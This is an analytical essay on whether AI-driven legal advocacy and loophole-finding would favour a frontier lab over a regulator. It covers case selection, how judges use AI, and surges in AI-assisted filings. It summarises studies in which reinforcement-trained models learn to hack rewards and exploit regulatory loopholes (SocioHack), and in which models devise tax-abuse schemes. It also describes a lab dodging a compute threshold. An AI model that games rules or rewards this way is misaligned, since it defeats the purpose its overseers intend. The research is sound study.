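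Each side judges the strength of the case with some error, and an error of a given size changes the estimated chance of winning most when the case is close. Suppose the defendant thinks the plaintiff's case is one standard deviation weaker than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff believes the case is exactly on the line between winning and losing, the plaintiff estimates a 50 percent chance of winning, the defendant puts it at 16 percent, and a trial is likely. If the plaintiff believes the case falls two standard deviations short of that line, the estimates are 2.2 and 0.1 percent, so the parties nearly agree. The cases that reach trial therefore tend to be close. If the stakes are equal for both sides, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches 50 percent as both sides' predictions improve, whatever the legal standard.

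Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones but only modest support for Priest and Klein's 50 percent prediction. Settlement can remove either the strong claims or the weak ones. In one study, experts reviewed medical malpractice files and found that 10 percent of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one. Thirteenth-century criminal prosecutions show the opposite pattern. For a time, judges ignored private settlements and took jury verdicts anyway, and juries found defendants guilty in 37 percent of the settled cases and 82 percent of the others. Around two-thirds of American cases settle, not the roughly 99 percent that Priest and Klein thought, so win rates need not be near 50 percent.

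If the agency knew how good the lab's AI was, it might withdraw or soften the orders it expected to lose and defend only those that were still close. The lab's win rate would then hardly change, even though it was getting much better results. If the lab kept its lead secret, the agency would overestimate its own chances, fight too many cases and lose more of them until it learned. A sudden run of wins would therefore be a sign of an edge that opponents hadn't noticed. If opponents already knew about the edge, a researcher trying to detect it would need to know about settlements and abandoned enforcement actions, many of which never become public.

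### Choosing cases and playing for rules

Galanter argued in 1974 that some parties do well in court because they go there often. One-shotters, such as people injured in car accidents, rarely use the courts. Repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, have many similar cases, little at stake in any one of them, and enough money to pursue their long-term interests. They know what to expect, keep specialists on hand, get to know court staff, and can accept losing a case now and then.

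Repeat players can also litigate to shape the law rather than for the money at stake. They settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. Galanter's best example is Stewart Macaulay's study of car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a statute requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a favourable reading of the statute. When the facts favoured the dealer, the manufacturer settled. Individual dealers mostly wanted money, so they accepted, and the courts were left with cases that suited the manufacturers.

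Choosing cases can matter as much as arguing them well. If a company has 20 similar disputes, with chances of winning that range from 20 to 80 percent, it can settle the others and take only the 80 percent case to judgment. Its odds of winning are then 4 times those of an average case at 50 percent, the same improvement that full representation gave the tenants in the district court. A model that predicted rulings accurately would make this strategy more effective, even if it wrote no better than a human. A win could also help the company in later cases, since courts may have to follow the precedent.

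A frontier lab is not an ideal repeat player, though, because in a fight over its newest model it may have a great deal at stake and few similar cases to choose from. The government has many, and can start by enforcing a rule against a company with worse facts and weaker lawyers. The lab chooses which orders to challenge, but only from those an agency decides to issue. Galanter classed disputes between agencies and the firms they regulate as ones where both sides are repeat players.

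Researchers still disagree about how much repeat play matters. In *A Classic at 25* (1999), Lempert argued that nobody had shown it was important in litigation. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, from the same symposium, replies that a large body of research confirms repeat players' relative success. Much of that research treats organisations as repeat players and individuals as one-shotters. But organisations also tend to be richer, and many of their claims are simple debts that almost any lawyer could collect. Their higher win rates are therefore weak evidence for Galanter's explanation, though his account of the strategy is more convincing than any estimate of its effect.

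### From a good lawyer to a superhuman one

The randomised studies mostly compare having a competent lawyer with having a badly prepared one or limited help. They don't measure how much better a superhuman lawyer would do than a competent one.

One reason to expect little effect from better lawyering is the ceiling in Osório and Luppi's model, which argument cannot raise. Comparisons among trained lawyers fit this view. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by Abrams and Yoon of a Nevada public defender's office that assigned cases to its lawyers at random. Each extra year of experience shortened sentences by only about 1.7 percent. If the big effects in Philadelphia came mainly from preparation, AI could supply that to both sides, and greater brilliance would add little.

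The case for a large gap is that human lawyers share much the same training and have limited time, so comparing them can't reveal the value of an argument they all missed. *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) shows that such arguments exist. The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly appointed the in-house judge who heard a fraud case, though the Commission had used such judges for decades. The argument worked regardless of how strong the evidence of fraud was, but it won Lucia only a new hearing before a different official. A lab would need an argument that won it more than that, in the particular case it had to win.

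An experiment could help decide between these views. Researchers could take cases that competent lawyers considered hopeless and ask judges to decide them afresh, some with the original losing brief and some with one written by the AI. The other side would need a strong AI to write its reply. If the AI's brief multiplied the odds of success by 3.2, a 10 percent success rate would rise to 26 percent, and about 90 decisions with each brief would usually be enough to detect the increase. Repeating the test with better models would show whether the success rate keeps rising or levels off, as it should if the law and the facts set a limit.

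An experiment on this would have to use real judges, because law students can decide the same case differently. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave one case to 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

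A cheaper test would use a model whose training data ended before a surprising ruling. Researchers could give it the case file and see whether it found the winning argument without a hint. They would also have to count the arguments it made just as confidently that courts later rejected, because a model that suggests 500 arguments may include the right one but be unable to pick it out.

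## How courts use AI and where judges' time runs out

Most federal judges in a recent survey had tried AI in their work, but few used it every week and hardly any used it to draft rulings. So a person with limited time would still read the lab's brief in the running example. AI could help that person find an argument the agency's lawyers had missed, but it also helps other people file cases that compete for the same person's time.

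### From the clerk's office to the draft order

Staff in the clerk's office first check that a filing follows the court's rules on matters such as format and length. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI for this on tens of thousands of appeal documents, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). In the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of last year's appeals, often by hand, and AI converts the handwriting into readable text. The conversion rarely decides a case, but it improves the chances of an argument that staff couldn't otherwise read.

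The judge and their law clerks, usually recent graduates, then have to work out what the dispute is about. Some judges ask AI to summarise long filings. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that AI is also used for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. It describes how Anthony Porcelli, a Florida magistrate judge, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

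Early adopters seem fairly careful. A joint group of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed 13 state and federal judges in late 2025, according to NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several of them treated AI like an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. A judge who works this way will catch many of the tool's mistakes. But the agency needs the judge to notice an argument that neither the judge nor the agency's lawyers had thought of, and AI used only to confirm what the judge knows won't supply it.

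Some courts are going further and using products designed for judges. The Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot in March 2026 with the start-up Learned Hand. The company says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its tool. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that people won't know whether it is reviewing their case.

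Drafting comes last, and it has produced the worst known failures. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that both later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chair that staff had used AI to draft the orders. The errors included misidentified people and misquoted state law, and neither draft had gone through the usual review in chambers. Courts fine lawyers for much the same lapses. But the opposing side may check a lawyer's brief before the judge relies on it, while a judge's order takes effect before the parties can check it.

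### How many judges use it, and what they are told

The best figures come from a December 2025 survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). They surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they studied, which did not include the Supreme Court. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that only 1.8 percent, or about two judges, used AI to draft orders or opinions for filing.

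With 112 replies, the 61.6 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and the judges who answered may have been unusually interested in AI or willing to admit using it. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts most likely to settle a dispute between a lab and a federal agency. The survey is also a year old, and use has probably grown.

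Judges also set different rules for their staff. A third allow or encourage AI in chambers, about 20 percent prohibit it, 18 percent discourage it without a formal ban and 24 percent have no policy, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Whether anyone in chambers uses AI to read the lab's brief could therefore depend on which judge gets the case. State courts appeared to be adopting AI even more slowly in spring 2025. In a national survey, 17 percent of court staff and judges said their court used generative AI, although 68 percent reported staff shortages (LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025)).

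The federal judiciary has had interim guidance on AI since July 31, 2025. It has not published the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate. The guidance warns judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when they use AI on novel legal questions. Users should verify everything the tool produces and remain accountable for it, and the guidance leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use. The first challenge of its kind to an order about a frontier model would almost certainly raise novel questions, so a judge who followed this advice would limit their reliance on AI in the case where the lab's advantage might matter most.

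A 24-member task force has identified more than 60 issues and may publish more detailed guidance within a year. Binding rules look less likely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were close to shelving a prominent effort to write them. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026 calls for a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decisions but doesn't replace them.

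The US Supreme Court is more reluctant. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett as disclaiming generative AI "because it would be insecure" and promising that the Court's opinions are not AI-generated. Justice Clarence Thomas said of AI, "I don't even know what that is." The other justices and the clerks may see AI differently, but these remarks suggest that a lab's final appeal would reach the court least equipped to counter the lab's AI with its own.

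Brazil's courts use AI more heavily. By 2023 the country's National Council of Justice had counted 140 AI projects in them, including Victor, a Supreme Court system that matches incoming appeals to issues the court has already marked as nationally important. According to the Council, pending cases fell from about 84 million at the end of 2023 to about 80 million a year later, even though a record of roughly 39 million new cases arrived in 2024. AI probably deserves only part of the credit, because in the same period judges closed large numbers of small tax-collection suits under a new policy that needed no AI. The figures show that a backlog can shrink while filings rise, but most of Brazil's cases are far more repetitive than a challenge to an AI regulation.

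### What is arriving at the courthouse

Lawsuits by people without lawyers have grown fastest. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses official records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For two decades, people representing themselves filed about 11 percent of cases. In fiscal 2025 they filed 16.8 percent, or 41,490 cases according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. If their share had stayed at 11 percent and the number of other filings had been the same, they would have filed about 16,000 fewer cases.

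The increase is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, which mainly require a well-organised story. It is almost absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which require sustained expertise. This is roughly the pattern to expect if chatbots are the cause. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that AI may contribute by changing whether a person turns a grievance into a lawsuit at all, before any lawyer or judge is involved. But everyone gained access to the same models at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group and don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

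Each case also takes more work. Courts record every motion, response, order and hearing as a docket entry. By the second quarter of 2025, entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158 percent above their average before ChatGPT. The cases aren't ending sooner, and Shah and Levy see little change in their quality. Law360 took a similar view in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

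Some judges are less worried. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, even though there are more of them. But easier filings can still take up more of a judge's time in total. If a clear complaint takes a fifth less time to understand but there are 60 percent more complaints, the judge spends 28 percent longer on them overall.

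Shah and Levy also tried to measure AI use from the text itself, by running 1,600 federal complaints through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers, and that in one study paraphrasing cut detection of AI text from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. False alarms seem to be a minor problem here, because Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Missed AI text is harder to rule out, so the true share may be higher.

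Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a November 2026 Stanford study on detecting AI text in court filings. The researchers built a benchmark called PhantomDocket from a set of comparison filings and nearly 1,000 filings in Charlotin's database that were known to contain AI text because judges had caught fabricated citations in them. They then used a tool called ScoreMix to estimate what share of new complaints looked more like the filings with fabricated citations than like filings written before ChatGPT.

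KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of 2026 civil complaints in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. In Santa Clara, the share was near zero in 2022. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that among people without lawyers there, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, and that about a third of complaints filed by lawyers also showed signs of AI.

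The researchers warn that an uncalibrated figure could support almost any conclusion. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints. Calibration helps a lot, but a method that learns from careless filings may miss AI text that specialists have rewritten. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford fellow who wasn't involved in the research, told Focal News that the use of AI doesn't indicate a document's quality.

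The number of lawsuits can also rise for reasons other than AI use. State civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* raises the possibility that AI caused the increase, although an NCSC researcher said nobody knew. AI is unlikely to explain the 11 percent rise, since the detector found AI text in 1 percent of federal complaints that year. Total state caseloads remain below pre-pandemic levels, according to NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, even though half of the court professionals surveyed in 2026 reported that theirs were rising. The surge in filings is well documented for some kinds of federal case but much less so elsewhere.

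### Delay, delegation or limits

Shah and Levy compare the courts to *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 after AI-written stories swamped its editors. A court can't stop taking cases, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Curl and colleagues expect judges flooded with legal work to either take longer or delegate more to assistants. Courts could also make it harder to file.

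Delay can grow much faster than filings do. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, each takes a random amount of work, and the average time from filing to decision is

1 / (capacity − filings)

If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 950, the average case takes about a week. If filings rise by 4 percent to 988, it takes about a month. Real cases take far longer because the parties need time to write and respond, but a small rise in filings also causes much longer delays in any court that is already close to full. Above 1,000 filings a year, the backlog grows until something else changes.

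In the dispute between the lab and the agency, delay helps the lab if a judge has suspended the order, but helps the agency if the order stays in force, because the lab's model gets older while the lab waits. The request for a preliminary injunction therefore matters more as courts get slower. Judges usually hear such requests before other matters, so a lab would probably get its first ruling quickly even from an overloaded court.

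Delegation keeps cases moving, but the parties then depend on whoever prepares the material for the judge. At a Stanford conference, panellists described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings, with three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer (Saxena 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). A four-hour morning leaves at most 2.4 minutes for each case. The judge may read only a summary written by a clerk or a machine, so a superb brief has little chance to change the result. In the contest model, decisiveness would be close to zero for anything left out of the summary.

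Limits on filings affect people unequally. The federal filing fee is $405, about double the median in state courts, and raising it would deter someone with a consumer credit dispute long before it deterred a lab. Limits on length are a better defence against a rich litigant. In an ordinary federal appeal, each side's main brief can have 13,000 words and the reply 6,500. A judge reading 250 words a minute can finish all 32,500 in a little over two hours, so the lab can't overwhelm an appeals court with briefs, however much its model can write. But it could still submit thousands of pages of comments while an agency was drafting a rule, and those would become part of the record that the court reviews.

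### What advocates know about their judges

TaxProf Blog distinguishes three asymmetries between advocates and judges. The institutional asymmetry is that private lawyers are free to experiment, while courts must consider security and legitimacy. The resource asymmetry is that large firms can spread the cost of AI over many clients, while courts have no comparable budget for developing it. The epistemic asymmetry is that a justice is easier to model than an advocate. A justice may hear 70 cases a term for more than 20 years and leave a huge public record of questions and opinions. Most Supreme Court advocates argue between five and 20 cases in a career, which would leave little data for modeling them.

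Neal Katyal, who has argued 54 cases before the Supreme Court, says knowing the justices' past questions helped him in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the successful challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs that the Court decided in February 2026. In a TED talk, he described preparing with a custom AI system built on Harvey and trained on every question the justices had asked in oral argument over 25 years. He compared its predicted questions with the real ones, and said it had also "predicted a possible escape route" that could win over Chief Justice Roberts.

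The talk caused an argument online, and TaxProf Blog suggested it may overstate AI's role. That doubt is reasonable, because Katyal is the only witness to most of the preparation and chose which predictions to show. A system that produces hundreds of questions will match some of the real ones, so the matches mean little without a count of the predictions that were wrong. Experienced advocates have long rehearsed before colleagues who play the justices, and those colleagues might have predicted the same questions. The challengers had also won in the lower courts, so their case wasn't hopeless without AI. The episode is at most evidence that a good advocate found the tool useful.

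It also provides little evidence of an edge over an opponent. The justices' questions are public, so the government's lawyers, who appear before the Court far more often than anyone else, could build the same system. The epistemic asymmetry is between advocates and judges, so it gives the lab an edge only if the agency's lawyers don't use the same record, or if the lab's model learns much more from it than theirs does.

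Lower-court judges may also be harder to predict. A lab can't know in advance which appeals judges will hear its case, and many trial judges have written little about the regulation of technology. The lab could still prepare cheaply for every likely judge, which no human team could afford to do. But knowing that a judge distrusts agencies doesn't give the lab a good argument that the agency exceeded its powers.

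### Experiments with AI as the judge

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the international criminal appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to federal judges. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics, much as law students had. Prompts that encouraged it to decide more like a real judge didn't change this. Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used Klerman and Spamann's car accident case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did about half the time.

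Following the law more often than judges do doesn't make the models better at judging, since some of the judges may have departed from the rule to avoid a result they thought unfair. The human experiments were also public before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen discussions of them. But if the pattern holds, a judge who relies on AI will respond more to precedents and less to sympathy. That would raise the value of legal research, which a lab's model would do best, and lower the value of a moving story.

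*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole trials instead. Using the files of 100 real Chinese civil cases, AI agents played the judge, plaintiff and defendant through five stages, from the opening of the hearing to the judgment. Another model then scored each judgment against the real one. Holding a trial instead of deciding directly from the facts raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi-K2.5 as the judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. Decisions about who was liable and for what share improved most consistently, by more than 0.4 points with every model. With DeepSeek and GLM, the overall result and the sums of money also came closer to the real judgments. The simulated judgments still differed considerably from the real ones, and they were least accurate on the sums.

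A smaller test on 30 cases bears more directly on how courts use AI now. Between stages, a model summarised the evidence and the points in dispute for the judge. When Chen and colleagues replaced only that model with a much smaller one, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.00. Holding the trial had changed the score by less than that for each of the three judges. A court that leaves every decision to humans but uses a weak tool to write the summaries may therefore be delegating more than it intends, although a human judge can go back to the documents when something looks odd.

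It is unclear how often human judges would do that. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions, much of it about software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant. They found large gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to AI advice and how those responses vary between judges.

### A second researcher or a predictable reader

A court's own AI could offset a stronger advocate's advantage by doing the weaker side's research. In the contest model, suppose the lab does ten units of effective legal work, the agency does one, and decisiveness is one. If the court's AI adds the same number of units to each side's case, the ratio of the lab's work to the agency's shrinks. The table gives the lab's chance of winning in two cases: one where the merits are even, and one that the lab would win 10 percent of the time against an equal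 opponent.

| Work the court adds to each side | Ratio of lab's work to agency's | Even merits | 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 85% | 38% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 65% | 17% |
| 90 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |

If a court's AI tool matches the lab's effort, the lab loses most of its edge, and if the tool does much more, the lab loses nearly all of it. A weaker model than the lab's can do this because the court only needs to find the arguments that matter, and checking whether the lab's brief leaves out an important precedent is easier than writing the brief.

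The calculation assumes that the court may use whatever it finds, but American judges are supposed to decide the dispute that the parties present. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned an appeals court decision based on a theory the parties hadn't raised. Judges can research the law on an issue already before them, so AI can help an agency that argued the right point badly. If the agency never made the point, it may have forfeited it, and a court that discovers the point itself won't always be free to use it. A court's AI therefore helps most when the weaker side has at least identified the right issues.

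The opposite worry is that AI makes the judge easier to write for. If a lab knows which commercial product a court uses, it can run its drafts through the same product and keep the version with the most favorable summary. The agency can do that too, but the side with more computing power and a better understanding of language models will probably do it better. It is harder to tailor a brief to a human reader, whose habits and doubts are private, than to a product anyone can buy. The advantage matters less if the judges also read the briefs, as they almost certainly would in an important appeal.

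*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that a judge who asks a model about a contract in chambers has in effect commissioned an expert report that neither party can cross-examine. It proposes that the judge either tell the parties in advance which model, version, prompt and settings the court will use, or give the task to a neutral expert. Advance disclosure would let the agency challenge a bad answer, but it would also let the lab tailor its briefs to the court's exact setup. A court could avoid much of that tailoring by disclosing the details after the final briefs are in and giving both sides a short time to respond before it rules.

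Another difficulty is that a frontier lab involved in a case may have made the model the judge is using. The federal survey covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whose makers are all plausible parties to a dispute over AI regulation, and legal products often run on the same companies' models. Even if the model treated its maker like any other litigant, the agency would have good reason to object. The court could use models from two companies with no stake in the case and read the briefs most closely where the models' summaries differed.

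## Finding loopholes and closing them

A company that finds a gap in a rule can profit from it without persuading a judge. Suppose the agency in the running example replaces its order with a general rule that labs must submit a model for testing if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The lab trains its next model with slightly less than that amount and makes up the difference by letting the model compute for longer when it answers questions. The lab has obeyed the rule, but the public gets an untested model as capable as the ones the agency was worried about.

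### From a gap in the text to a patch

The company first has to find a loophole and check that the wording allows it. Then it changes its conduct, usually without telling anyone. The government has to notice the change, work out why the rule doesn't cover it, and agree on new wording. The company's gain is roughly its monthly profit from the loophole times the number of months until the new wording takes effect, minus the cost of finding and using the loophole. AI makes the search cheaper, so more loopholes are worth looking for, but how long a loophole stays open often matters more.

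A recent mistake in Estonia is close to the best case for a government trying to close a loophole. In late 2025 the Estonian parliament passed amendments meant to cut the tax on remote gambling from 6 to 4 percent in stages. According to a lawmaker's account in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, a ministry comment in September added the words "skill games", a correction in November removed them, and the version for the second reading brought them back. The law therefore taxed only games of skill, and online casinos owed nothing from the start of 2026. *From Slip-Up to Solution* puts the loss at about €2 million a month. Parliament corrected the law in February, according to SBC News (2026), so if the gap lasted two months it cost about €4 million, less whatever the casinos paid voluntarily. Lawmakers learned of this gap almost at once and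 agreed that it was a mistake. A lab would keep its loophole secret if it could, and might have allies in the legislature who wanted to leave the law unchanged.

### What a small model found

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, and models often learn to score well without doing what their developers wanted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether the same training teaches a model to exploit laws, which also have thresholds, exceptions and a purpose that the text captures only partly. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested citations.)

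Their test, SocioHack, has 72 simulated regulatory settings. In 32 of them, the researchers took real rules whose loopholes the authorities later closed, and removed the fixes. One covers the American securities rule that lets company insiders trade shares under plans made in advance. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

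The model receives the rule, its role and how outcomes will be scored, but no instruction to look for loopholes. It writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences and scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring plans more likely. Each successful exploit is also turned into a patch, which is added to the rule's text for the next round. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward.

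The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from 2025. After ten rounds, it had found exploits matching 61 percent of the historical fixes, and 91 percent of its exploits matched a historical fix. The table compares the 61 percent with the results of three methods that used the same number of attempts but didn't train the model.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
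| Untrained, all attempts at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Untrained, in rounds with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Untrained, recombining earlier attempts | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Trained | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Asking the untrained model many times recovered 54 percent of the historical fixes, so training added only about 7 points. The model had probably read about many of these loopholes. In a setting about airline tickets, one of the trained model's plans matched nine of the ten known fixes. The plan included booking a cheaper flight with a connection, getting off at the connection, and taking only carry-on luggage so that no suitcase travels on to the final airport. Travellers have discussed these tricks online for years.

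Memory of training data could also explain a more striking result. In a setting about drug patents, the model exploited loopholes in roughly the order in which American institutions had dealt with them, in 2003 and 2013, and then turned to practices that pending bills would restrict. A model trained on text about those bills could also take that last step, which Liu and colleagues present as a sign of novelty.

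The fictional settings are a better test of reasoning because nobody had written about those worlds. The untrained model found 61 percent of the fixes there, so it can't have been relying only on memorized cases. But the planted loopholes follow well-known patterns, and a language model drafted the settings, so these problems may be easier than those in real law.

Training didn't help in these settings. The trained model only equalled the best untrained method on the synthetic ones, and on the fictional ones it scored about 9 points below simple repetition. The untrained model's score also varied by 16 points between the synthetic and fictional versions of the same loopholes, so a 7-point gain from training looks fragile. In training's favour, a version of the model trained only on the historical settings beat the versions trained directly on the planted ones by more than 15 points, although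 that figure is for the best of several versions.

About 13 percent of the trained model's distinct historical exploits matched no known fix. These are only candidates for new loopholes, because no lawyer checked whether they would work.

Liu and colleagues then ran five of the historical settings for 100 rounds to see whether patching would eventually close every loophole. The model found 12 loopholes in the National Basketball Association's salary cap and 65 in the airline rules, and was still finding them late in the run. AI also wrote the patches, and many of them blocked the wording of an exploit but left the underlying trick available.

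However, the later loopholes were worth less. The highest score came by round 36 in four of the five settings and at round 50 in the other. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five settings. A regulator might reasonably call that progress, but it took as many as 58 extra constraints, which honest companies would also have to follow.

An AI decided whether each plan succeeded and whether it matched a known fix. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 matching decisions and accepted about 90 percent of the AI's readings of what a plan involved. Neither check covers whether a real official or judge would have let the plan stand. Nobody in the simulation can rule that a plan obeys the text but defeats the law's purpose, as real courts sometimes do. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also far weaker than a frontier lab's internal model, so its score is a poor guide to how many loopholes a lab would find.

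### Tax schemes with a human grader

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether two models from 2024 could devise tax schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote out 36 known American schemes in detailed steps, which took at least nine hours of expert time per scheme. They then gave the models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A human expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 in 7. The original schemes were public, but only in outline, and the researchers conclude from the low scores that remembering them helped the models little.

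One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer owns most of an investment fund that makes two bets, one of which loses whatever the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet, and most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund sells the winning bet. If each bet moves by $100 and the taxpayer's share falls from 80 to 20 percent between the sales, the taxpayer reports a net loss of $60 although the fund lost nothing. Both sales fall in the same tax year, which avoids the limits that Congress put on such paired bets.

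The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers made each of the 36 schemes unworkable by changing one step, then asked newer models whether the result was at least arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 schemes, 100 of which are sound, and o3 screens them. At the rates in this test, it would approve about 97 sound schemes and 300 broken ones, so about three-quarters of the approved schemes would fail. Current models are surely better at this, but both a company and a tax authority would still need experts to check the list, much as lawyers have to check an AI's citations.

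The company can tolerate more doubt. Under American tax law, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme can avoid penalties if the scheme has a "reasonable basis", even if it would lose in court. Many taxpayers just hope that nobody audits them. A lab could likewise act on a merely arguable reading of a safety rule and wait to see whether the agency objects.

### Chips that fit beneath a threshold

Nvidia found a loophole in American export controls on AI chips without needing AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. About a month later Nvidia had the A800, a version of its restricted A100 chip with slower connections to other chips, and the H800 followed. Both kept most of the computing power that had worried the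 government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on connection speed, so slowing the connections no longer helped chips avoid the controls. Officials said the new rule would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The rule took effect in November 2023, about a year after the A800 appeared.

The revised rule was also meant to prevent the next workaround, in which buyers would combine a larger number of smaller chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It did this by limiting performance density, a chip's performance score divided by its area. If a company cuts a design with a score of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into four chips, each has a score of 2,000, below the main limit of 4,800. But each also has a quarter of the area, so the density is still 10, and the rule restricts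 such chips above 5.92. Exporters of some chips just below the limits also had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one tier of the new limits began. It was much slower than the H100 at training models but had fast memory, which matters for running them. The government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. Nvidia gained more from a change of policy in January 2026 than it could have from any skill in reading thresholds. Until then, a more powerful chip, the H200, had faced a presumption of refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the new case-by-case review, whose conditions include independent testing in the United States.

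This loophole was easy to find because the rule stated the thresholds, so Nvidia's work was mostly engineering. The government took a year to close it. Public consultation doesn't explain the delay, because the 2022 and 2023 rules were both interim final rules, which an agency can put into force before it considers public comments. Officials probably needed most of the year to see what the new chips could do and to agree on how much trade to give up, and better drafting software would have shortened only part of that work.

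The Bureau can close some gaps faster, without writing a new rule. When the government withdrew a later rule on AI chips, it became unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau settled the question with guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

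### Whether the company or the state has the advantage

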